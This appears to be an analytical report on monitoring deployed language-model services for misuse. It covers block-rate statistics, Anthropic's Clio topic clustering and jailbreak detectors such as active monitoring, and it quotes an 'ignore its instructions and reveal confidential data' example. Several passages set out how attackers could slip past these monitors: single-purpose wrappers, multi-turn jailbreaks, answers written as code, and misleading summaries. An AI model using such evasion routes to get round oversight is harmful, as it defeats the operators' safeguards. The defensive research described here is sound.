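An operator should compare the number of blocks with the block rate before looking at any breakdown. If a new client doubles the traffic and its users behave like existing users, the number of flags doubles but the rate stays at 0.49%. The rate can also hide an attack. If a client sends 200,000 harmless requests through the invented service on the day of the campaign and none triggers the filter, the rate falls to 0.45%, below its usual level, even though the campaign has added 490 flags.

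Counting flags by category can make the campaign easier to detect. Suppose the invented service has four categories of equal size, with 1,224 flags each on an ordinary day. If the categories vary independently, 5% variation in the total corresponds to 10% variation in each, and with sampling noise the standard deviation of one category is about 127. If all 490 extra flags fall in one category, its count rises by 3.8 standard deviations, and an alarm set at three goes off on the first day. If the flags spread evenly, each category rises by only about one standard deviation. The operator also now has four alarms that can go off by chance instead of one.

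Counting flags for each account can be even more powerful. Suppose 100,000 harmless users send ten requests a day each, and the filter wrongly flags 0.4% of those requests. If false alarms are independent, about one of these users a day will get three or more flags. If ten accounts send the campaign's 700 attacks, each will have about 49 flags. In practice false alarms cluster, because someone writing a crime novel may trigger the filter repeatedly, but 49 flags are still worth investigating. Counting by account does not help if 700 accounts send one attack each.

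Counting blocked inputs and blocked outputs separately can show how far an attack got. A rise in blocked outputs without a rise in blocked inputs may mean someone has found wording that passes the input filter but leads the model to write harmful text. It may also mean the model has changed, so an Azure customer should check the breakdown by model version.

Model changes seem to cause trouble. When Mujtaba (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum about false positives, someone replied that restrictions seemed somewhat higher in GPT 5.4 models and suggested trying GPT 5.1 or 5.2. This is only one person's impression, and the restrictions could come from the filter or from the model's own refusals.

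Filter changes are harder to check on Azure because there is no breakdown by version. Microsoft's audit log includes configuration changes, so it should show when a colleague has adjusted the filter. Customers have to choose where to send the log before they can save or search it, so it's best to do this before anything goes wrong. The log covers administrative operations and may not show when Microsoft has updated the classifiers.

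Block rates could also change because a customer misunderstood the filter settings. Microsoft's June 2026 guide says the "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, but labels it "least restrictive". A customer who trusted the label could tighten the filter while trying to loosen it, and then see a sudden rise in blocks.

### Adding up several days

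Suppose the campaign's flags are spread over many accounts and categories, so no breakdown helps. If the campaign continues, the operator can still notice it by adding up the small daily rises. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which engineers use to monitor factories, does this. Each day the operator calculates *z*, the number of standard deviations by which flags exceed their baseline, and updates a running total *S*:

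*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − 0.5)

An alarm goes off when *S* rises above 5. On ordinary days *z* is about as often negative as positive, and subtracting 0.5 keeps pulling *S* back to zero. *S* can't go below zero, so a quiet month doesn't delay detection of a later attack.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same formula and recommends subtracting half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect quickly. Subtracting 0.5 therefore suits a rise of about one standard deviation.

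The campaign has an average *z* of 1.92, so it adds an average of 1.42 to *S* each day. Starting from zero, *S* reaches 4.27 after three days and 5.69 on the fourth, when the alarm goes off. Chance will move this by a day or more in either direction, but detection is still much faster than with the two weeks of random samples in the previous section.

To compare alarms, statisticians use the average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before the alarm goes off. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. JMP, another statistics program, publishes figures for this rule and for an alarm at three standard deviations. With one sample a day and a standard deviation of 255 flags, they give:

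| Extra flags a day | Rise in standard deviations | Three-deviation alarm | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 days | 465 days |
| 64 | 0.25 | 281 days | 139 days |
| 128 | 0.5 | 155 days | 38 days |
| 255 | 1 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 510 | 2 | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 765 | 3 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

The campaign's 490 flags are close to the table's row for 510, which is consistent with an alarm on about the fourth day. This alarm's advantage over the three-deviation alarm is largest for small rises and disappears for large ones, so an operator might reasonably use both.

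The row with no extra flags shows the false alarm interval, 465 days (about 15 months), for a rule that looks for both rises and falls. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) explains that the two-sided figure combines the two one-sided ones. A rule that watches only for rises should therefore give a false alarm about half as often, or once every 930 days.

A rule that averages 465 days before a false alarm can still raise one within a year. In a simulation by SigmaXL, which makes statistics software, half the runs of a cumulative sum chart had a false alarm within 255 samples, though nothing had changed. For a rule with an average of 465 days, half the runs would have a false alarm within roughly 320 days.

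False alarms will probably come more often than this in practice, because a real operator has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from past traffic, while the textbook example assumes both are known. If the baseline is 64 flags too low, the average wait for a false alarm falls from 465 days to 139. Modest growth in traffic could cause an error of that size, since 64 is 1.3% of the invented service's daily flags. Using the trigger rate instead of the number of flags would correct for growth.

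The formulas also assume that one day's variation is independent of the next day's, but weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic and a news story can last for days. ISO's *Control charts*, an international standard on cumulative sum methods, treats such dependence as a special situation. One simple precaution is to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

If the operator recalculates the baseline every month from recent traffic, a long campaign will gradually become part of the baseline and stop triggering the alarm.

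### When the block rate falls

It's tempting to read a fall in blocks as good news. It may instead mean that attackers have found a way past the filter.

Suppose half of the invented service's usual 1,000 attacks a day switch to a technique that the filter always misses. The filter used to catch 450 of those 500, so the number of flags falls by 450 a day, to 4,446, and the number of attacks that get through rises from 100 a day to 550. If all 1,000 attacks switched, the filter would catch none of them, but the dashboard would still show 3,996 flags a day, all of them false alarms.

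The 450 missing flags amount to 1.8 standard deviations, again too few for a three-deviation alarm. A cumulative sum that tracks only rises would stay near zero, so the operator needs a second running total for falls, which uses −*z* in place of *z*. This total would grow by about 1.27 a day and just pass 5 on the fourth day.

A rise and a fall in flags can also offset each other. If the campaign began in the same week that half the usual attacks switched technique, the total would rise by only 40 flags. A breakdown by account or category might still show both changes.

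Block rates also fall for harmless reasons. If a customer sets a category to label harmful content without blocking it, Azure's RAIRejectedRequests will fall while RAIHarmfulRequests stays about the same. A more accurate filter could remove 450 false alarms a day without missing any more attacks. Microsoft may also have cut off the customer, so no requests reach the filter. Le (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum about an error message that mentioned unusual behaviour, and a moderator replied that Microsoft's abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource.

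An analyst could check whether attackers have switched technique by looking for accounts that are still active and used to trigger the filter often but no longer do. Some of those users may have given up on forbidden requests. Reading their recent unblocked conversations would help show which ones had, and would probably find missed attacks much faster than reading a random sample of all traffic.

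### Whether the dashboard has caught attacks

Microsoft does not appear to have published evidence that the dashboard has caught an attack. Qiyang's announcement describes possible uses but gives no example of a customer using it in these ways. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* discusses growing misuse at some length and mentions more than 100 operations by the team that tests its AI systems, over 11,000 submissions to its security response center, and help in dismantling a fraud network. The report does not attribute any of these to customers' block rates.

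Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of how a company might respond to an attack. Someone tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal confidential data, Defender alerts the security team, and the team adds the attacker's phrase to the blocklist. Even in this example, the alert comes from a detector that recognised one request, not from the block rate. Adding the phrase would also increase the number of later blocks even if attacks did not increase.

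The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the dashboard doesn't help detect attacks. Microsoft's customers would be the ones to notice a suspicious rise in the block rate, and a company that stopped an attack on its chatbot has little reason to announce it.

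## Topic groups in Anthropic's Clio system

Microsoft chose the four categories on its Azure dashboard in advance, so the dashboard can't show when people start asking about a fifth subject. An operator can avoid this problem by deriving the topics from the traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this at Anthropic. Claude models summarise a large sample of conversations, and a program sorts the summaries into groups that nobody defined beforehand. Similar tools already existed for other kinds of text, but Tamkin and colleagues claim the first in-depth analysis of direct traffic on a major AI assistant.

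Anthropic mostly runs Clio on samples of all conversations. It has also run Clio on flagged conversations alone, which produces a distribution of rejected topics without fixed categories.

### From conversations to topics

First, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user's overall request was. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out names and other identifying details.

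A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can measure how far apart in meaning any two summaries are.

The program then groups the embeddings with k-means. It picks *k* centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic chooses *k* based on the sample size, and *k* can be in the many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own group.

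A larger Claude model names each group after reading 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. Claude also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. In research runs, the program drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.

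Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, nearly all of it for the first step. At that price, processing the invented service's 1,000,000 daily requests would cost about $490, if each request were a separate conversation of average length.

### How accurate the groups are

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, which is the more relevant figure for an operator who wants to sort blocked requests. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the subjects and partly to Claude's evasiveness about them, which also made the test conversations worse.

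Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones left out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. They also checked 183 groups of real conversations, in which an average of 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong.

These results don't show whether a small new attack would form a group of its own. The subjects in the first test had nearly 1,000 conversations each on average, and an attack may have far fewer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

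### Where filters and topic groups disagreed

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used Clio to look for errors in the company's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. They took 500,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from 31 October to 13 November 2024, and a Claude model rated each one from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). They then compared the average rating in each topic group with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

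The classifiers flagged several harmless topics too often:

- job applications and CVs, perhaps because they contain personal details, which also appear in attempts to track people
- programming questions related to security or networking
- the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game
- choosing profile pictures

Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged some topics too rarely. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

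The comparison treats the model's ratings as the truth. This is reasonable, since they correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on the 200 conversations that staff checked. But if the rating model and the classifiers both miss a new jailbreak, their results will agree and the topic won't stand out. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got harmful content, because Claude may have refused.

An operator who watches rejected topics needs to know about these errors. If the filter often flags CVs by mistake, their share of blocked requests will rise whenever more people are looking for work. Correcting the filter also changes the distribution of rejected topics. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, Anthropic refined its classifiers after learning about the Dungeons & Dragons problem. That would reduce the number of blocked requests about the game even if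 players kept asking the same questions.

### Abuse that only a group revealed

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which a group of conversations led Anthropic to remove accounts. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that a network of automated accounts was producing spam. Platformer reports that the network appeared on Clio's map as an "island", separate from the popular topics.

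In the second case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

The spam case is good evidence for grouping all traffic, but not for watching rejected topics. Requests for keywords are acceptable on their own, so a filter that checked them one at a time would probably have allowed them. The paper doesn't report how many accounts were involved or how long they had been active, so it is hard to tell whether Clio detected the spam early or late.

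Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects unfamiliar kinds of misuse. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about US politics, Clio grouped them, and staff examined the suspicious groups. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

A few months later, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described a companion method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. It usually follows one user instead of grouping many. A model summarises each of the user's interactions, then summarises those summaries. This can reveal a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements, even though each click on its own looks like someone testing a website. The model also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned.

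In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic credits both methods and its classifiers but does not separate their contributions. Readers therefore can't tell which of them produced the first sign of misuse in any of the report's cases.

### Fixing the topics and the baseline

To monitor a topic distribution, an operator has to count the same topics every day. Clio's groups are unsuitable for this because two runs on the same data produce different groups, as Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). If an operator compared daily runs, a topic that Clio had split into two groups could appear to have shrunk by half. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and Clio's groups to understand what each category contains.

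The operator could therefore run the grouping once, choose a list of topics from the result, and have a model assign every later request to one of them. Some requests will still be hard to place. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group.

A group's name can suggest something worse than the typical conversation in the group, because Claude builds the hierarchy under instructions to slightly prefer groups that "clearly describe harmful behavior". For example, Anthropic says ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". An operator who chose topics to monitor by how alarming their names sound would end up monitoring some harmless ones.

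Once the topics are fixed, several weeks of counts provide a baseline for each. Suppose one topic on the invented service normally gets 200 flags a day, with ordinary variation of 20%, or 40 flags. Sampling noise raises the standard deviation to about 42 flags. If all 490 of the campaign's extra flags fall in this topic, its count rises to 690, about 11.5 standard deviations above normal. The same campaign raised the total number of flags by only 1.9 standard deviations.

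If the attackers instead spread their requests evenly over 24 topics of this size, each topic would rise by only half a standard deviation, and the total would be the better signal.

### Comparing two whole distributions

An operator can also ask whether the topics as a whole have changed. The chi-square test compares the observed count in each topic, *O*, with the expected count, *E*, which is the topic's usual share multiplied by the day's total:

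χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

The sum runs over all the topics. If every count matches its expected value, the result is zero. The larger the result, the less likely it is that chance alone produced the difference.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Let *p* be a topic's usual share, *q* its share today, and *m* the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

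The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no topics in common. A topic with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's half of the formula.

Suppose the invented service's flags are spread over 24 topics of about 200 flags each, and each topic varies independently by 20% from day to day. The typical results would be roughly:

| | Ordinary day | Campaign day |
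|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 210 | 1,200 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.025 |

Both numbers clearly rise on the day of the campaign. But the textbook limit for chi-square, with 24 topics and a 5% chance of a false alarm, is about 35, and it allows only for sampling noise. An ordinary day gives 210, so the alarm would go off almost every day.

Setting the limit from the number's values on many past days fixes this. In this example, only about one ordinary day in 20 would exceed 320, and the campaign would still be far above that. Jensen–Shannon divergence also needs a limit based on past traffic, because it has no built-in threshold for an attack.

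Neither number shows which topic grew, so the operator still has to look at the individual counts and then read a sample from the topic with the largest rise. Of 50 random flags from the topic that went from 200 to 690, about 36 would come from the campaign, compared with four or five of 50 from the whole service.

### When a new group appears

A campaign may concern a subject that isn't on the operator's list of topics. K-means assigns every summary to the nearest centre, however far away it is, so requests about the new subject would be added to an existing topic. The analyst would see that topic grow and then find that the new requests have little to do with its name.

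A category for requests that fit no group is useful. The operator can measure how far each request is from its nearest group centre and set aside those that are farther than 99% of past requests. On the invented service, this category would normally contain about 49 flags a day. If all 490 of the campaign's extra flags fell into it, the count would rise elevenfold. The operator could then group these requests separately to see whether they share a subject or are unrelated.

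Chi-square has trouble with a topic that has never appeared before, because its formula divides by the expected count, which is zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence still works, and would reach about 0.05 if all 490 extra flags were in a new topic, twice its value if they were in a familiar one.

When a known topic grows, the analyst can compare the new requests with past samples. A new group has no past samples, and the operator doesn't know how well the filter handles it, so it makes sense to read more of its requests before deciding anything.

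A new attack won't necessarily appear as a new topic, because Clio's usual summary describes what the user wants and largely ignores how they ask. This helps when attackers reword the same request, since Clio groups all the versions together. But if a jailbreak works for many subjects, the requests that use it will be scattered among existing topics. Tamkin and colleagues mention that Clio's first step can describe the user's prompting style instead of the subject. Grouping by style might reveal a prompt that many people are copying, like the one in the role-play case.

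### The cost of watching many topics

If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, an alarm for rises of three standard deviations in one topic will go off by chance about once every two years. Applying the same alarm to 24 topics will produce about one false alarm a month, and applying it to 1,000 topics will produce more than one a day.

An operator with 1,000 topics could raise the limit to 4.7 standard deviations, which would bring false alarms back to about one every two years. In the topic that normally gets 200 flags, it would take 199 extra flags to trigger the alarm instead of 127. The campaign, with 490, would still trigger it, but a campaign a third of that size would not.

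In practice there would be more false alarms than this, because 4,896 flags over 1,000 topics average about five per topic, and large jumps in such small counts are more common than a bell curve predicts. As a compromise, the operator could use Clio's hierarchy to set alarms on a few dozen broad topics and examine the narrow ones only when flags rise in a broad one, although a small campaign might go unnoticed in a broad topic.

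### Attacks the filter doesn't flag

Rejected topics have the same blind spot as the trigger rate, because they contain only what the filter already recognises.

The operator can avoid this problem by counting all requests in each topic, flagged or not. Suppose the topic that normally gets 200 flags a day has 500 requests a day in total, and that this total also varies by 20%. The campaign's 700 extra requests would raise the total by 6.8 standard deviations, even if the filter caught none of them. A 10% random sample would still show a rise of about 5.7 standard deviations and would cost about $49 a day at the 2024 price.

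This works only if the topic is narrow. If the topic normally contains 5,000 requests, the campaign raises the count by 0.7 standard deviations. A group that disguises requests for exploit code as ordinary debugging could go unnoticed among thousands of programmers.

Comparing flagged with unflagged traffic also gives a flag rate for each topic. If a topic doubles in size while its number of flags stays the same, people may have found wording that gets past the filter, or the topic may have attracted more harmless users. The operator could tell which by reading a sample of the unflagged conversations. A similar comparison revealed the under-flagged role-play group, but here the operator looks for a change over time and doesn't need a model to rate every conversation.

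Attackers could also try to make the summaries misleading. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio may miss harmful behaviour because of errors or deliberate evasion, so failing to find any doesn't rule it out. Sumers and colleagues keep the exact instructions for their summarising model secret to make it harder to attack.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and many would object to a company reading their conversations to look for attackers. Clio reduces how much staff have to read. Tamkin and colleagues tested its privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of Clio's summaries of them. Almost all of the final group descriptions got the best privacy score, and none got an unacceptable one. An automated auditor gave these scores, and it was right 98% of the time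 on a separate set of test examples.

But these results apply to research runs. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises users that such runs extract only general patterns. In safety runs, Anthropic keeps small groups and skips the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Attackers would be hard to ban without this tracing, and a minimum group size could hide an attack by a handful of accounts. Users therefore have to rely on Anthropic's access controls, which limit the results to a small number of staff.

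Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers test the research version. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing the originals. If such studies reveal misuse, Anthropic shares summary data about it with its safety team. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they did not succeed.

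In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented patients and extracted their medical histories in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real system, while Annamalai and colleagues argue that wider access to the results makes it more realistic. They favour formal privacy guarantees. *Urania* (2025) offers one through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This limit suits published research, but an operator looking for attackers eventually has to identify particular accounts.

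Counting topics is probably less intrusive for that purpose than the alternatives, though a model still has to process every conversation it counts. On the invented service, an analyst could investigate the campaign by reading 50 flagged requests from one topic instead of thousands of random requests, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong.

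## An experiment on jailbreaks that change over time

Requests that use the same jailbreak may cover many topics, but in each case the model answers a question it would normally refuse. Piet and colleagues tested whether an operator could find new jailbreaks from those answers. Their experiment is probably the most direct public test of the third signal, an unfiltered input with an unusual response.

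### Ten months of jailbreaks

The data run from February to December 2023 and contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. Because WildChat also contained some jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues generated a response to every request, read the 1,200 requests whose responses a moderation tool flagged as harmful, and removed the 54 jailbreaks they found.

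About 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated posts from sites such as Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 prompts and discarded duplicates, role-play stories and prompts that worked for only one harmful question.

The other 3,000 are partly simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and 188 archived copies of the site contained 76 usable jailbreaks. Nobody knows how often people used each one, so Piet and colleagues drew ten a day at random. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), to imitate novices who choose a well-known one. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. Each jailbreak became available on the day its net votes peaked. They then paired nearly every jailbreak in the data with its own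 harmful question.

The jailbreaks are therefore real, but for more than three-quarters of them the dates come from a model of how people choose. The 3,000 draws also use only 74 of the 76 texts, each about 41 times on average. This makes detection easier, because the same jailbreak has often appeared before with a different question.

### How a fixed detector got worse

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of labelled data, using a version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They then left it unchanged, and over nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

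These figures are for a strict threshold, at which the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests. At a looser threshold, which wrongly flags 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, compared with 2.0% over the whole period. An ageing detector is therefore a bigger problem for operators who want very few false alarms. The last month's figures come from a single run, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

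An operator would be unlikely to notice this decline from the trigger rate. If a filter on the invented service went from missing 0.2% of the 1,000 daily attacks to missing 5.5% over nine months, it would end up raising 53 fewer flags a day, but the service's daily flag count ordinarily varies by about 255.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

One remedy is to have people label each week's requests and retrain the detector on them, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues compared it with self-training, which needs human labels only for the first month. After that, the current detector labels the new requests, and the next version learns from those labels as if they were correct.

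| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A detector can improve by learning from its own labels as long as jailbreaks change gradually, as they did in these data. Suppose a new jailbreak shares half its wording with a familiar one. The detector labels the whole text as an attack because of the familiar half, so the next version of the detector also learns the unfamiliar half. It can then recognise a later jailbreak that borrows only from that half.

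If a new attack is too different from earlier ones, the same process makes the detector worse. The detector labels the attack as harmless, and the next version learns to label similar requests the same way.

Self-training also did worse when Piet and colleagues tried to make it cheaper. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the detector they never retrained. Retraining every two months instead of weekly lowered this to 96.3%. When they started with a full month of labels but retrained only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, it caught 97.8%. Differences of half a point between single runs are weak evidence, but they suggest cheaper self-training may be no better than never retraining the detector.

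### Active monitoring

For attacks that look nothing like earlier ones, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring, which ignores the wording of a request and tests its effect. A general-purpose jailbreak has two parts, a wrapper that gets the model to drop its restrictions and a harmful question. If the wrapper really works, it should also work with other questions. The method has four steps:

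1. The model answers the request, and OpenAI's moderation tool checks the response for harm. If the tool finds none, the process stops.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the wrapper from the question. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. A program puts ten other harmful questions into the wrapper, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral 7B, a small open model.
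4. The moderation tool checks the ten responses. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the program flags the original request.

The last step counts kinds of harm instead of harmful responses because some prompts work for only one purpose. If a long story leads the model to write violent scenes, the model may ignore each new question and continue the story. All ten responses would then contain the same kind of harm, so the score would be one. If the wrapper is too weak, the model refuses most of the questions and the score is also low. Piet and colleagues chose questions that the models refused when asked directly, so a high score is good evidence that the wrapper caused the harmful responses.

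Active monitoring needs no labels or training, but it can require a lot of computing. When Piet and colleagues prepared the WildChat data, the moderation tool flagged the responses to about 5.8% of the harmless requests. At that rate, the invented service would send about 58,000 harmless requests a day to the second step and generate 580,000 test responses, more than half as many as it generates for its users. It would need much less computing if its model rarely wrote harmful text.

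### Familiar attacks and unseen ones

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. The second figure is lower because the first step drops any request whose response looks harmless, even if the user was trying to jailbreak the model. (The paper's introduction misprints the result as a true positive rate of 4.1%, which is actually the miss rate.)

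The self-trained detector caught 99.8% of attempts at the same false positive rate. It does better on familiar attacks because it has learned from many similar prompts and can recognise a jailbreak whether or not it works. Active monitoring starts from scratch with each request, and any step can fail. Some wrappers worked once but were too weak to work for five kinds of harm, and others were so long that they nearly filled Mistral's context window. The self-trained detector can also block a request before the model answers, while active monitoring needs the answer, which the attacker may already have received.

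The results were very different for two kinds of attack that were not in the data, AutoDAN and GCG. Both are programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply, and GCG's text often looks like gibberish. Piet and colleagues combined each of 32 AutoDAN texts and 24 GCG texts with 50 harmful questions.

| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Prompts that produced harm | 77% | 74% |
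| Of these, caught by active monitoring | 51% | 79% |
| Of these, caught by the self-trained detector | 10% | 14% |

Active monitoring mostly failed at the second step, because GPT-4o-mini had trouble finding the wrapper when part of the prompt was nonsense. The test used only 56 different attack texts, so it was smaller than the number of prompts suggests. Other texts might give quite different percentages, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

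Piet and colleagues argue that missing the first use of a jailbreak matters little, because a popular one will soon appear again. Active monitoring caught about 40% of all AutoDAN prompts, including those that produced no harm. If every use had an independent 40% chance of detection, the operator would catch at least one of the first five uses 92% of the time. With the self-trained detector, which caught 9%, the figure would be 38%. But the misses probably aren't independent, because if GPT-4o-mini fails to separate a wrapper once, it will probably fail again.

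The two methods can also work together. According to Piet and colleagues, 57% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught 75% of those. These percentages would fit seven missed jailbreaks, of which four produced harmful responses and active monitoring caught three. Seven is too few to show much about familiar attacks, so the test on AutoDAN and GCG is better evidence for using both methods.

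### What an analyst would see

Piet and colleagues think active monitoring has too high a false positive rate to be used for retraining a filter automatically, but they suggest using it to show analysts possible new threats. On the invented service, a false positive rate of 1% would mean 9,990 false alarms a day, 2.5 times as many as the filter produces.

If the campaign's 700 attacks used a jailbreak like AutoDAN's, active monitoring would add about 280 flags. If the number of false alarms varies by 5% from day to day, or about 500, the extra flags would not stand out in the daily total. But the second step has already extracted the wrapper from each request, so the operator could group flags with similar wrappers. If the attackers all used the same wrapper, their 280 flags would form a conspicuous group. Piet and colleagues did not test this grouping.

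False alarms in the experiment had two main causes. Mistral sometimes answers a harmful question without any jailbreak, so a blunt request can pass every step. The moderation tool also reacts to sensitive words, and it flagged a summary of a study about parents' awareness of child abuse.

An operator can't assume that the false positive rate will stay at 1% in other deployments. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on selected harmless prompts may produce a very different rate on real traffic. The 1% is more believable because WildChat's prompts come from real users, but a bank's customers, for example, ask a chatbot different things.

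### What the experiment leaves out

Every jailbreak in the data is a single message. An attacker can also spread a jailbreak over several turns that each look innocent, and then there may be no wrapper to extract. *SafeDream* (2026) studies these attacks and measures how early a detector warns of them, in turns before the model complies. Active monitoring can't warn before the model complies because it starts from a harmful response.

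Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker who did know could write a wrapper that works for only one kind of harm, and it would never reach the threshold of five. Piet and colleagues left out such single-purpose jailbreaks because people can't reuse them for other questions and so, they argue, use them less often. But someone who wants an exploit for one particular server doesn't need a jailbreak that also works for hate speech.

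The jailbreaks date from 2023, and the model used to test them was small even then, so active monitoring could miss newer attacks. For example, if a jailbreak hides its question in a cipher, a powerful model might decode and answer it while Mistral fails to decode it. The operator could run the tests on the deployed model instead, but this would cost more.

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that active monitoring depends on the moderation tool to detect harm. Piet and colleagues compared six tools or models and chose the most accurate, which had a false positive rate of 1.14% in their tests. Responses to jailbreaks can be much harder to judge. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a group of automated evaluators classified 16.4% of violating responses as acceptable and 37.9% of acceptable ones as violating.

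If the first step missed 16.4% of harmful responses, active monitoring could catch at most 83.6% of effective jailbreaks, however well the other steps worked. The 95.9% figure appears to leave out these misses, because it covers only jailbreaks whose responses the moderation tool recognised as harmful. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by asking the model to write its answer in code.

### Later studies of unfamiliar attacks

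Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on newer traffic, but later studies also find that detectors do worse on unfamiliar attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 collections of prompts and measured the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless request. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. This test measures differences between collections, not changes over time, but a new jailbreak presents much the same problem because the detector hasn't been trained on it.

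An operator could also look for new attacks in the requests themselves. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats requests that differ greatly from its training data as possible new jailbreaks, and it recognised 96% of them in its own tests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on six threats that had got past a filter made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. AdaptiveGuard flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples for four of the threats, and none for the other two, both kinds of misinformation, because those requests looked ordinary. Active monitoring might well miss the misinformation too, since an ordinary-looking request has no wrapper to test.

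Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look at a series of attack prompts instead of judging each one alone. They compare the model's internal response to each prompt with its responses to every known attack method. For each method they compute a *p*-value, roughly the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. A low value means the new prompt probably didn't come from that method. They then average −log *p* over the last ten prompts and take the lowest average among the known methods:

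evidence = min over known methods (average of −log *p* over the last ten prompts)

An alarm goes off when the evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, which means that no known method explains the recent prompts well. In tests with 11 attack methods, this rule detected 46% of switches to an unseen method. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole series detected 65%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 series from a single known method. Methods that resembled known ones were the hardest to detect, though those are probably the ones an existing filter is most likely to block by itself.

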